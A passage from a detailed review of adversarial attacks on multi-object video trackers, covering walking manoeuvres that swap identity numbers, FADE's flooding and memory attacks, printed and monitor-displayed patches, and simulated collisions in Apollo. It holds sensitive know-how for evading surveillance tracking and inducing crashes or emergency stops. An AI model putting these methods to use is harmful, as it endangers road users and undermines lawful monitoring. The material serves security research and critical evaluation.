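IoU(attacker, target's track) + IoU(target, attacker's track) > IoU(attacker, own track) + IoU(target, own track)

To meet this condition, the attacker must get close to the target's predicted position, and the attacker's own track must predict a position close to the target.

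Wang and colleagues used an optimiser to find suitable paths, then reduced them to two manoeuvres that people can perform. In Go-and-Stop, the attacker approaches the target quickly from behind and suddenly slows. The filter predicts the attacker's position as if they had kept moving at the same speed, which puts the prediction on top of the target. In Stop-and-Go, the attacker waits ahead of the target, lets them pass and then speeds up in the same direction, so the attacker's predicted position lags near the target.

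Here is an invented example of Go-and-Stop, with boxes 60 pixels wide. The attacker is number 1 and the target number 2.

| IoU | Attacker's real box (70 to 130) | Target's real box (100 to 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Track 1, predicted at 102 to 162 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Track 2, predicted at 95 to 155 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

The correct pairing totals 1.15 and the swapped one 1.35, so the tracker swaps the identities. This happens partly because the target is 5 pixels ahead of their own track's prediction. If track 2 had predicted the target's position perfectly, the correct pairing would have totaled 1.30 and the swapped one 1.27. When the boxes are equal in size and lie on one line, the swapped pairing can at best tie if the target's position is predicted perfectly. Real boxes are rarely that steady, and an attacker can keep trying for many frames.

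The optimised version does this automatically, using the camera's position and lens settings to calculate a step of up to 35 centimetres in every frame that brings the two swapped pairs closer together. Each attempt in the simulator could last up to 15 seconds. Wang and colleagues optimised the paths against SORT and replayed them to five other trackers. They also had people perform the two simple manoeuvres in front of a real camera. The table gives the results for a surveillance camera, with the rates for ordinary crossings in brackets.

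| Tracker | Simulated attacker | Real people, similar clothes | Real people, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
| OC-SORT | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

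SORT also failed every time in two simulated driving scenes with pedestrians, and in 83% of runs with vehicles. The other trackers' results varied more. ByteTrack failed 45% of the time when people crossed in front of a stopped car, compared with 16% for ordinary crossings.

Simulated attacks succeeded more often than real ones for several reasons. The simulated attacker planned every step, and the simulator supplied perfect bounding boxes. The real attackers relied on judgement, and the real detector was less reliable when one person hid the other. The two simulated people also looked identical, which helped the attack against trackers that compare appearance. Real attacks still succeeded up to 45% of the time, and on most trackers their success rates were well above those for ordinary crossings, even though the attackers could not see the tracker's output.

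Despite StrongSORT's zeros for transfers, the attacker's own number changed in 60% of the surveillance trials on StrongSORT and in 80% on BoT-SORT, usually without passing to the target. A person who only wants to shed a number may therefore only need to change speed abruptly. Ordinary crossings might also cause some of these switches, which the comparison trials can't rule out because they counted only transfers.

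In 15 trials with two real cars, the transfer rate ranged from 0% on StrongSORT to 66.6% on OC-SORT. Wang and colleagues ran one simulated scene with Baidu Apollo's driving software. Two pedestrians walked along a pavement and the attacker performed Go-and-Stop. The target inherited the attacker's history and so seemed to turn towards the road. The car braked hard, although the target was walking straight ahead.

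### What one fixed pattern could do

A printed pattern on one person cannot reproduce BankTweak, which needs different images in consecutive frames and changes to both people. TraSw also alters two people at once. A patch could try to do half of the job by making its wearer resemble somebody else, but the distances in the BankTweak example suggest that this would not be enough. Suppose person 1 uncovers a pattern that makes them resemble person 2, while person 2 looks normal:

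| Cosine distance | Track 1's record | Track 2's record |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, wearing the pattern | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Person 2, unaltered | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The correct pairing has a total distance of 0.92 and the swapped one 0.97, so both people keep their identity numbers. A tracker that rejects distances as large as 0.90 would reach the same result, because person 2 fits track 2 better and the tracker would match person 1 back to track 1 by position.

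If person 1 wears the pattern from the start, it becomes part of track 1's stored appearance. The distances between people and the wrong tracks might then fall from 0.90 to 0.07. The correct pairing would still have the lower total distance, but by only 0.10 instead of 1.76. The pattern therefore removes most of the protection that appearance would give against a swap when people cross paths, though it does not cause a swap by itself.

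A patch that imitates another person's appearance would be most useful combined with a manoeuvre such as Go-and-Stop, but none of these attacks combines the two. Wearing similar clothes already has some of the same effect, and it doubled the real attackers' success rate against Deep OC-SORT in the surveillance trials.

Printed patterns can fool appearance matching in a different task, re-identification, which is the search for one person across several cameras. The clothing patterns in *advPattern* (2019) cut the rate at which the correct person ranked first from 87.9% to 27.1%, and wearers impersonated a chosen person with a 47.1% success rate. This result is notable because most digital attacks on re-identification do not carry over to the physical world, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023). But the pattern makes images from different cameras less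 alike and images from the same camera more alike, so it might even help a tracker keep the wearer's identity number within one camera's view.

F&F is the closest model for a single patch because it needs changes around only one person, and at the default settings each false box extends beyond the real one by a tenth of the person's width and height. Timing is the difficulty, since the person's identity number changes when the real box comes back. A printed patch cannot switch itself off, but it might stop working briefly as the wearer turns or moves out of its effective range. The returning box could then match a track built from false boxes. Zhou and colleagues left physical tests to future work.

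Even then, the wearer would have a new identity number, but the old one would not necessarily pass to anyone else. For it to pass, another person has to be near the stray track at the right moment. AdvTraj shows that an attacker can arrange this without a patch, by walking up to someone.

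## Attacks on trackers that carry identity in a learned memory

Most attacks described so far target trackers that draw boxes and then match them to tracks. Query-propagation trackers do both in one neural network, without a Kalman filter or a minimum-overlap requirement. *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, by Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, introduces FADE, a pair of attacks designed for these trackers. One floods the tracker with false tracks, and the other corrupts what it has stored about real ones. Both use digital noise or simulated camera interference, not patches.

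### How a vector carries an identity

Query-propagation trackers build on DETR, a detector that starts with a fixed number of learned vectors called queries. A transformer, a network in which vectors exchange information, compares the queries with the image and with one another. It then outputs a box and a confidence score for each query, and a low score means the query matches no object.

*MOTR* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) turned this detector into a tracker by passing some of the vectors on to the next frame. In the first frame, MOTR has only detect queries, which look for new objects. If a detect query finds a person with a high enough score, its output vector becomes a track query. In the next frame, the track query looks for the same person, outputs a new box and is updated with the person's latest position and appearance. Every box from one track query gets the same identity number,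 so MOTR needs no separate matching step. It deletes a track query only after its score has stayed low for several consecutive frames.

During training, the detect queries learn to ignore anyone who already has a track query, so that the tracker doesn't keep starting new tracks for the same person. This learned suppression serves the same purpose as non-maximum suppression.

Later trackers keep this design but change how they find or remember people. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *MOTRv2*, added a separate detector, YOLOX, to suggest where new people might be. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, introduced CO-MOT, which follows each person with a small set of similar queries, so that the others can continue if one drifts. Gao and Wang (2023), in *MeMOTR*, gave each track a long-term memory that changes by only 1% per frame:

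new memory = 0.99 × old memory + 0.01 × current output

MeMOTR leaves a person's memory and track query unchanged when that person's score is 0.5 or lower. The tracker in *Samba* (Segu, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2024) also ignores uncertain views, but it keeps updating a hidden person's vector from the vector's own history and from the other tracks.

These trackers do best when people look alike and move unpredictably. On DanceTrack, a benchmark of group dances, Samba's tracker scores 67.2 HOTA, against 47.7 for ByteTrack. On the street scenes of MOT17, ByteTrack scores higher than MOTR, at 63.1 to 57.8. New designs continue to appear, such as *TAQ-MOTR* (2026).

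### Why older attacks lose their target

Tracker hijacking depends on a Kalman filter and a minimum overlap, and MOTR has neither. F&F surrounds a person with false boxes, and it also depends on how the tracker matches the real box when that box returns. PapMOT needs two overlapping boxes on one person to survive non-maximum suppression, but MOTR's suppression is learned and has no fixed overlap limit for an attacker to target.

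MOTRv2 is a partial exception, because an attack on its separate detector changes the suggestions that the tracker receives. In all these trackers, noise designed to move a box also changes the image features from which the network updates its queries, so an older attack can do damage even when the mechanism it targets is missing.

### The flooding attack

FADE's flooding attack takes queries that have found nobody and tries to turn them into lasting tracks. It adjusts the pixels to minimise a weighted sum:

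flooding loss = a × average of (1 − score)² + b × matching cost − c × similarity to real tracks

The weights a, b and c are fixed. The score term pushes the confidence of each false query towards 1. The matching cost is low when a false query's output closely fits a real object, so reducing it makes the tracker more likely to confuse the two. The similarity term compares each false query's vector with those of real tracks in the previous frame, so that the false query resembles a known person reappearing.

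Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a tracker can pass only a limited number of queries to the next frame, so false tracks push out real ones. This is doubtful as a general description, since Zeng and colleagues write that MOTR's set of track queries varies in length, and Segu and colleagues describe this whole class of trackers the same way. Only the number of detect queries is fixed, and in MOTRv2 even the number of detector proposals varies. Software may still impose a limit, but Bouzidi and colleagues give no value for it.

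False tracks could also suppress the detection of real people. Yan and colleagues measured how well MOTR detected dancers with and without its track queries. Its mean average precision, a standard detection score, was 42.5% with them and 60.6% when they were removed after training. Extra false queries might make this suppression worse. But the same test on MOTRv2 showed a difference of only 1.4 points, and flooding damages that tracker badly, so suppression is unlikely to explain all of the damage.

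### The memory attack

The memory attack leaves the number of tracks alone and tries to make each real track lose its person. It minimises

memory loss = a × average cosine(hₜ, hₜ₋₁) + b × average ‖hₜ‖²

where hₜ is a track's vector in the current frame and hₜ₋₁ is its vector in the previous one. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a person's vector was (3, 4) and is now (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96. If the noise changes the current vector to (4, −3), the cosine is 0. Real query vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. The other term shrinks the vector towards zero, which erases the information in it.

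MOTR does not compare a vector with its predecessor. The loss is a proxy, based on the assumption that the tracker will no longer find the same person once the vector has changed direction. Bouzidi and colleagues tested this on MOT17 by removing each term in turn. The full attack reduced Samba's HOTA from 62.9 to 48.0. The score recovered to 61.6 without the cosine term, but only to 52.3 without the shrinking term. The cosine term, which breaks the link between frames, therefore causes most of the drop in HOTA.

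The published algorithm maximises these losses, but they have the intended effect only when minimised. The code presumably reverses the sign.

### Results against older attacks

In the digital tests, the attacker knew the whole tracker and could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives HOTA scores, so a lower number means a more damaging attack. Daedalus is the older attack that makes a detector output huge numbers of false boxes.

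| Benchmark and tracker | No attack | Daedalus | Hijacking | F&F | FADE memory | FADE flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17, MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| MOT17, MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 39.3 |
| MOT17, MeMOTR | 67.4 | 42.4 | 55.9 | 54.5 | 41.6 | 41.4 |
| MOT17, Samba | 62.9 | 54.4 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 45.5 |
| MOT17, CO-MOT | 58.2 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 41.7 | 37.3 |
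| MOT20, MOTR | 55.1 | 42.1 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 40.4 | 42.6 |
| MOT20, MOTRv2 | 59.6 | 29.3 | 58.3 | 58.9 | 56.7 | 29.6 |
| MOT20, MeMOTR | 69.6 | 62.5 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 37.7 | 57.7 |
| MOT20, Samba | 62.5 | 59.9 | 54.7 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 46.9 |
| MOT20, CO-MOT | 64.3 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 33.4 |

FADE's strongest result is on MeMOTR in the crowded scenes of MOT20, where its memory attack lowers HOTA from 69.6 to 37.7, while Daedalus lowers it only to 62.5. FADE also clearly beats Daedalus on Samba. In the other seven rows, even the better of the two FADE attacks leads by less than 3 points, and on MOTRv2 it is slightly behind on both benchmarks. Targeting memory seems to help mainly against trackers with a long-term memory, and not always even there, since the advantage on MeMOTR almost disappears on MOT17.

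Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for box-matching trackers are ineffective against these trackers. Their MOTRv2 results on MOT20 support this, since hijacking and F&F barely change its score, but on MOT17 hijacking damages MOTR nearly as much as FADE does. MOTR seems fragile in general. Noise optimised to make its output wrong, with no tracking strategy, lowered its HOTA on MOT20 to 40.1, slightly lower than under either FADE attack. The same kind of noise left MeMOTR at 60.7.

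The identification scores also show that flooding rarely created many lasting false tracks. On MOT20, flooding cut Samba's identification recall from 58.2% to 13.8%, but its precision only from 98.3% to 95.2%. At most 5% of the tracker's remaining boxes could therefore have been false, and most real people were missing from the output. MOTR was an exception on MOT20, where its precision fell from 74.8% to 49.3%.

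An attacker would need to know which tracker was in use. In a separate test with three attacked frames, flooding noise made for MeMOTR lowered MeMOTR's HOTA on MOT17 to 29.1, while noise made for the other four trackers left it between 55 and 61.

### One attacked frame and a gap of 15

Bouzidi and colleagues use a MOT17 video tracked by MeMOTR to illustrate the lasting effect of flooding. They attack only frame 10. In frame 11, the tracker has lost every track, including the false ones. It is still tracking nobody in frame 20 and does not start new tracks until frame 25.

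A setting in MeMOTR may explain the length of the gap, although neither paper makes the connection. On MOT17, Gao and Wang keep a lost track for 15 frames before deleting it. Suppose the noise changed people's vectors while keeping their scores high. MeMOTR would store the changed vectors, which would then fail to match anyone in the next clean frame. Their scores would drop, so MeMOTR would stop updating them. This rule is useful when a person is hidden, because it protects the stored vector, but here it would keep the changed vectors from being corrected.

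The bad track queries could also stop the detect queries from finding people, since Gao and Wang observed that tracked objects sometimes suppress the detection of new ones. Once the tracker deleted the bad queries after 15 frames, it could detect everyone again. If this explanation is right, the gap would shrink to 10 frames with the settings for the driving benchmark BDD100K and grow to 30 with those for DanceTrack. This would be easy to test by changing only the number of frames before deletion.

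The long-term memory should hardly change in one frame. Only 1% of it is replaced per frame, so replacing half takes 69 frames. Yet heat maps from Bouzidi and colleagues show the stored identities becoming almost indistinguishable under the memory attack. New tracks might account for this, since MeMOTR copies the full current output into a new track's memory.

A single 15-frame gap cannot explain the benchmark results. MOT17 videos average nearly 800 frames, so the gap would remove about 2% of the boxes in a typical video, but flooding lowered MeMOTR's detection score, DetA, by 40%, from 57.9 to 34.8. Either the researchers attacked many frames in each video or the tracker often took much longer to recover. They report that each perturbation lasts one frame, but not how many they used per video.

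### Simulated camera interference

Bouzidi and colleagues approximated a physical attack by simulating two kinds of camera interference, one that blurs the image and one that adds coloured stripes. They based the simulations on effects that earlier researchers had produced in real cameras. Each simulated attack lasted three frames.

On MOT20, the memory attack lowered MOTR's HOTA from 55.1 to 36.2 with blur and to 41.8 with stripes. The other four trackers lost between 5 and 8 points. Some of that loss may come from poor image quality alone, because the tables include no results for unoptimised blur or stripes of equal strength.

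Bouzidi and colleagues ran these tests without a real camera and list the lack of hardware validation as a limitation. The attack is also slow, taking about three seconds per frame to optimise on a consumer graphics card. To avoid this delay, they suggest preparing perturbations in advance on another tracker, but the attack transferred weakly to MeMOTR, so this approach is less promising against trackers with a long-term memory.

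### Would a patch work?

Bouzidi and colleagues consider patches a poor fit for attacking multi-object tracking because patches are static, conspicuous and designed against single-object trackers, while camera interference affects everyone in view. They did not test a patch, and they cite the PapMOT paper in support even though Long and colleagues designed PapMOT to attack multi-object tracking.

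They are right about scale, since one person's patch cannot disrupt 150 tracks. But the wearer may only want to lose their own identity.

A printed patch's static pattern is a bigger problem for the attacker when the tracker uses a learned memory, because the memory attack works by suddenly changing a person's vector and a printed pattern looks much the same from one frame to the next. A pattern worn from the start could even make the wearer easier to follow.

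A patch might have a better chance of creating a phantom track. It would have to make one detect query score high enough to start a track, then stay in view so that the track query kept detecting it. MOTR has some protection against this because Zeng and colleagues insert false tracks during training to teach the network to drop them. A pattern that looked like a person in every frame would probably be harder to drop than noise that lasted one frame.

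None of the patch studies discussed here includes a query-propagation tracker, so their success rates may not carry over to MOTR or its successors.

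## Why pixel noise fails in real scenes, and what printed and displayed patches achieve

TraSw, F&F, BankTweak and FADE all add noise to video frames before the tracker receives them. Long and colleagues built a printable patch because they consider such attacks ineffective in physical scenes. They ran several noise attacks on recorded video for comparison but reported no attempt to print or project the noise, so they offer no experimental evidence for this claim. Other researchers have printed noise and photographed it, with mixed results.

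### Why an attacker cannot install the noise

Noise attacks usually alter pixels across the whole frame, including the road, the sky and other people. Someone standing in the scene controls only their own clothes and belongings, so they couldn't reproduce the noise in front of a camera. This doesn't show that the noise would fail if someone could reproduce it.

Timing is a further obstacle because most of these attacks compute new noise for every frame, using the frame itself and often the tracker's current state. To print the noise in advance, an attacker would have to know where everyone will stand and what the tracker will have stored about them. A print also shows only one pattern, so it can't reproduce a sequence such as BankTweak's. A screen could play a prepared sequence, but it could respond to the tracker only if the attacker could see the tracker's output. Flooding is a partial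 exception, since Wu and colleagues produced false boxes by reusing one noise pattern in every frame.

### What a camera does to faint noise

Digital attacks keep their noise faint so that people won't notice it. Long and colleagues capped one of the attacks they compared at changes of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, the same limit as in FADE's tests. A passing cloud changes pixel values by more than that, but whether faint noise survives depends largely on how fine its pattern is.

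Suppose the noise is a single-pixel checkerboard alternating between +8 and −8. Halving the exposure reduces it to +4 and −4. If the camera moves to twice the distance, each pixel covers four of the old ones, two at +8 and two at −8, and the noise averages out to zero. Blur does much the same, and video compression tends to discard any fine detail that remains. If the noise were in blocks 16 pixels wide, doubling the distance would shrink them to 8 pixels but leave them at full strength.

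Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that adversarial changes fool a network far more often than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger. Random sensor errors largely cancel when a network combines many pixels, whereas an attacker chooses each pixel's change to push the result in the same direction.

### When researchers printed the noise

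Kurakin and colleagues also provided the strongest evidence that pixel noise can survive a camera. They attacked a classifier, which names the main object in an image, by changing pixel values by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. They printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. Many still fooled the classifier, although the researchers had not adjusted the noise for the camera.

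The conditions were favourable, though. The phone pointed almost straight at the page in normal indoor light. Software then used QR codes in the page's corners to crop each photo and warp it back to the original shape and size. That step removes the changes in scale and angle that a walking person would cause.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested the effect of distance. They added noise to 100 pictures of stop signs to hide the signs from the detector YOLO, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. One method changed pixel values by 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the noise was not always faint. The table gives the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that failed once printed and photographed.

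| How the noise was made | Destroyed at 0.5 m | Destroyed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| One large step (fast sign) | 78% | 82% |
| Many small steps (iterative) | 32% | 86% |
| Search for a small change (L-BFGS) | 51% | 93% |

About two thirds of the iterative attacks still worked at 0.5 metres, but nearly all failed at 1.5 metres. The 1.5-metre figures are based on few signs, because the detector recognised only 28 of the 100 unaltered prints at that distance, and the published rates are consistent with counting only those 28.

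Greater distance does not always weaken the noise. When Lu and colleagues used the fast sign method against a traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate (the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the classifier) fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. They attribute this to a coarser pattern that is easier to make out from a distance, though the longer-range figure appears to be based on only nine signs. They conclude more broadly that a given pattern works best at one distance and worse at others, which would be a serious handicap against a tracker that watches someone approach for several seconds.

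Neither experiment used a tracker. There is a good case that nobody could install the noise attacks on multi-object tracking in a real scene, but I found no record of anyone trying and failing. The one attack on multi-object tracking that researchers tried in real scenes without success was the original hijacking patch by Jia and colleagues.

### Making a pattern that survives

Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that works from most viewpoints. In the same month, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, published a method for doing so, expectation over transformation (EOT), which PapMOT's training also uses. An ordinary attack optimises a pattern for one exact image, whereas EOT finds the altered image x′ that maximises

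E[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x))], averaged over t drawn from T

Here x is the original image and y is the wrong answer the attacker wants. T is a range of changes, such as rotations and lighting, and t is one of them drawn at random. P is the probability the network gives to y, d measures how different the altered image looks from the original, and λ sets the weight of that difference. At each step, the optimiser draws new random changes and adjusts the pattern to improve the average result across them. A patch attack on a detector works the same way, with its own loss in place of the probability.

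Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 flat images. In simulation, they enlarged the images by up to 40% or shrank them by up to 10%, tilted them by up to 22.5 degrees, shifted them, and varied the brightness and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer in 96.4% of views. Many of the alterations were imperceptible, even though the simulated noise had a standard deviation of up to about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale. Faint patterns can therefore survive considerable disturbance if the attacker designs them to.

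They then made physical objects and photographed each one 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and a baseball as an espresso in 59. For these objects, the simulation varied the lighting from half to double the normal brightness. It also included random colour errors, because the 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next.

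Making a pattern work across a wider range of views requires a larger change. By Athalye and colleagues' measure of visible difference, the average change to their simulated 3D objects was about 100 times as large as the average change to the flat images. The pattern is also not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range, and if the range is too wide, no pattern will work. It may therefore be impossible to make a patch that fools a camera at every distance from 1 to 20 metres.

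Lu's group changed its position within five months. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported physical objects that fooled the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but the method needed large changes.

A patch makes large changes to the pixels in a small area. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their own noise, which alters every pixel slightly, with the adversarial eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues made in 2016, which alter a few pixels by a large amount. A patch that runs from black to white spans all 255 levels, so it keeps plenty of contrast even if the lighting halves it. Smoothness losses such as PapMOT's push a patch towards broad areas of colour, which survive distance and blur for the same reason as the 16-pixel blocks.

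Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen shows, so colour needs separate treatment. Sharif and colleagues mapped their colours to ones the printer could produce, while Athalye and colleagues made the pattern tolerate colour errors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep their patch's average colour near mid-grey, penalise sharp changes, and require a minimum amount of variation so that the patch doesn't become a plain grey square.

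None of this helps in a hijack, where the pattern must change over time, so Ma and colleagues used a monitor. A print with a switchable effect might be an alternative. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a fixed patch whose effect changes when the attacker applies a cheap trigger, either over the patch or away from it. For a hijack, the trigger would have to act within about a frame of the right moment.

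### PapMOT's printed patches

Long and colleagues trained three patches to fool FairMOT, each on a different pedestrian dataset, then tested the printed boards on ByteTrack, which the patches had not been optimised against. But the two systems' detectors had been trained on several of the same datasets. Each board was 50 centimetres square, which Long and colleagues put at about 30% of the size of an adult 1.6 metres tall, and left the face uncovered.

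In one scene, a person walking alone kept the number 1 without the patch. When the person wore it, the detector drew an extra false box and drew the person's own box much less accurately, and the tracker changed the person's number within 30 frames, about a second of ordinary video. In another scene, a person in white passed in front of a person in black. Both kept their numbers without the patch, but when the person in white wore it, the tracker gave that person two numbers, 1 and 3, with an identity switch as the two people passed. In the last scene, described earlier, a person's number changed as they walked behind a fixed patch.

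These are demonstrations, which Long and colleagues describe as qualitative, and they report neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. The scene with one person is the most convincing, because white, black and photographic boards of the same size left the wearer's identity number unchanged. The crossing is weaker evidence. In Wang and colleagues' recordings, ByteTrack passed an identity number from one person to another in 8% of ordinary crossings by people in different clothes, so one pass with the patch and one without it cannot rule out chance.

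Long and colleagues also tested the patches at distances from 0.5 to 10 metres. One worked from 0.8 to 3.1 metres, another from 1.1 to 3.6 and another from 1.2 to 4.1, so no single patch covered the full 0.8 to 4.1 metres sometimes given as the effective range. A person walking straight towards the camera at 1.4 metres per second would cross any of these patches' ranges in about two seconds, which is barely long enough for a switch that takes 30 frames.

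The wearer also has to face the camera. Long and colleagues conclude that the angle should generally stay within 15 degrees, although one patch worked up to 30. They suggest adding rotation to the training, even though they already list it among their EOT changes. The existing rotation probably turns the patch clockwise or counterclockwise within the image, which doesn't reproduce how the patch narrows when the wearer turns away.

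This limit matters for surveillance cameras, which often look down on people. If a camera is 2 metres higher than the patch, it views the patch at an angle of 29 degrees from 4.1 metres away, and more steeply at shorter distances. The published tests only varied how far the wearer turned sideways, but a patch seen from above is similarly foreshortened. The working range therefore suits a camera near head height in a corridor or doorway better than one on a high ceiling.

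The patches produced more false boxes in darker images. Long and colleagues varied the brightness by changing the camera's ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the light it receives. This tests exposure more than lighting. A low ISO setting gives a dark but clean image, while a camera in a dark street would normally raise its ISO and add noise, so the result does not show that a printed patch would work better at night.

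### Range in later tests of person detectors

Recent patches that only hide people from a detector have similar limits. Yan and colleagues tested a printed patch 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, and made 20 attempts for each combination. The patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres, and was more reliable from the front than at 30 degrees. They describe 1.5 metres as a far-range view in surveillance, but many cameras are mounted higher than that above the people they film.

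Distance alone is a poor basis for comparing patches, because the detector responds to how large a patch appears in the image. Through the same lens, a 24-centimetre patch at 1.5 metres looks as large as a 50-centimetre one at 3.1 metres. The 2026 test therefore covered much the same range of apparent sizes as PapMOT's, at about half the distances.

The 2025 driving test was more demanding. Its pattern, on a sheet of A4 paper less than half as wide as PapMOT's board, hid a pedestrian once the car was within 4 metres. But the two tests used different cameras and detectors, and Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that physical attacks are highly sensitive to both the camera and distance. Hiding a person is also a different task from keeping a false box beside them, so a range measured for one kind of patch may not apply to the other.

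### ControlLoc on real roads

Ma and colleagues ran the most systematic real-world test of a patch against a multi-object tracker. They mounted a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car and played an ordinary advertisement with four adversarial frames inserted. One frame contained the pattern that moves the car's bounding box, and the other three contained the pattern that hides the car. Another vehicle approached from behind and filmed the car with a camera configured like the one in Baidu's Apollo project. Apollo's detector and tracker then processed the video.

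ControlLoc's pattern is easier to design because it has to work for only a few frames, while a patch meant to hide a car throughout an approach must work at every distance. Ma and colleagues could therefore use EOT over a narrower range of distances and concentrate on colour changes and on views from directly behind and from the next lane.

They tested all 72 combinations of four sideways camera positions about a metre apart, three light conditions and six backgrounds, with five videos of each. Using the same success condition as in the digital tests, the attack succeeded in 283 of the 360 videos (79%). The table averages the published results over the six backgrounds, so each figure for one position under one light condition covers 30 videos.

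| Light | Move-out, position 1 | Move-out, position 2 | Move-in, position 3 | Move-in, position 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 20,000 lux) | 60% | 90% | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Cloudy (about 8,000 lux) | 70% | 80% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Night (about 70 lux) | 53% | 70% | 87% | 80% | 73% |
| All | 61% | 80% | 88% | 86% | 79% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the effect of light to the screen, which looks dim to the camera in bright sun and glares at night. The camera might hardly see an unlit print at night.

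The success rate varied more with position, from 61% to 88% across the four positions, than with light, from 73% to 87%. Pulling the track from right to left worked in 83% of videos and from left to right in 74%, but each direction had its own three backgrounds, so the backgrounds may explain some or all of that difference.

The original hijacking patch failed in all 360 videos, even though Ma and colleagues gave it the same EOT training as ControlLoc and used the setting that had worked best in their digital tests. It had already failed to create the right box in most of those tests, where the patch was edited into the video, so the camera was not the only cause of its real-world failure.

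In ControlLoc, the attacker knew the detector completely and could film the target road beforehand. All the road tests used one detector and one tracker, and they took place on the researchers' own grounds with little traffic. Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial driving system, and they cite earlier research that found adversarial attacks generally have limited effect on such systems.

### From a hijacked track to a collision

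A car that loses a track may still drive safely, so Ma and colleagues also tested how the vehicle would respond. They ran Apollo's full driving software in the LGSVL simulator, with other vehicles, pedestrians, rain and fog. They measured how far, how fast and for how long the hijacked tracks had moved in the road tests, then injected those displacements into the software without showing the patch to a simulated camera. The simulation therefore tests the consequences of a hijack, not whether the monitor would fool a camera in rain or fog.

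The paper gives two different averages for the result. The introduction and conclusion put it at 84.4%, while the section that describes the experiment has 77.5%. The abstract's separate figures show where the difference comes from:

| Outcome in the simulator | Abstract | Section on the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Collision (move-out) | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| Unnecessary emergency stop (move-in) | 96.3% | 82.9% |
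| Average | 84.4% | 77.5% |

The collision rates are nearly the same, so almost all of the gap is in the emergency stops. The lower average is safer to use because it is broken down by speed and position. Without an attack, the car had no collisions or unnecessary stops.

Speed had opposite effects in the two scenarios. In the move-out attack, a slow vehicle may recover the correct track before reaching the car ahead, so higher speeds generally made a collision more likely. In the move-in attack, a fast vehicle may pass the parked car before the false track moves far enough to make the vehicle brake, so the attack worked less well at high speeds.

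If the injected displacements represent only successful hijacks, multiplying the road and simulator success rates gives a rough estimate of how often the whole attack would work. The result is about 51% for a collision (0.71 × 0.72) and 72% for an emergency stop (0.87 × 0.83). These estimates assume that the two stages are independent and that the range of simulated speeds resembles real driving.

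### AttrackZone's projector

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022) introduced AttrackZone, an earlier physical attack that uses projected light against single-object trackers. These trackers start with one chosen object and look for its best match in each new frame, so they have no identity numbers to mix up. AttrackZone targets Siamese trackers, which produce a heat map of where the object is likely to be. The projected patterns change the heat map and pull the tracker's box away from the object. Across digital and physical tests, the attack achieved its goal 92% of the time and took 0.3 to 3 seconds on average.

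Projected light can change as quickly as the image on a monitor and can reach surfaces that the attacker doesn't own, but ambient light can wash it out. Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AttrackZone, say that projection depends on a dark environment. ControlLoc's monitor still worked in 77% of videos on sunny days.

Ma and colleagues argue that AttrackZone cannot be extended to multi-object tracking. It relies on the tracker separating one target from the background, which a multi-object tracker does not do. It also computes its patterns from gradients through the tracker, but the rules for matching, starting and deleting tracks have no usable gradients. Making the false location score highest is enough to fool a single-object tracker, but an attack on a multi-object tracker must also make the false box overlap the existing track enough to match it, and make the real box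 disappear.

The point about gradients is the least decisive, because ControlLoc does not need gradients from the tracker either. It chooses the false box's position with a simple overlap rule and optimises only against the detector. A projector might be able to display ControlLoc's patterns in the dark, but AttrackZone's method of designing patterns does not transfer to multi-object trackers, and its 92% success rate is little evidence of how well an attack on them would work.

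### Which attack was first

Three groups each claim the first physical attack on multi-object tracking or on the driving systems that use it. These claims are mostly compatible when each is limited to what that group tested.

| Attack | Attacker's tool | Target and effect | Real-world evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrackZone (2022) | Projector | Pulls a single-object tracker's box away | 92% success across digital and physical tests |
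| PapMOT (2024) | Printed board | Changes identity numbers in a multi-object tracker | Three demonstrations |
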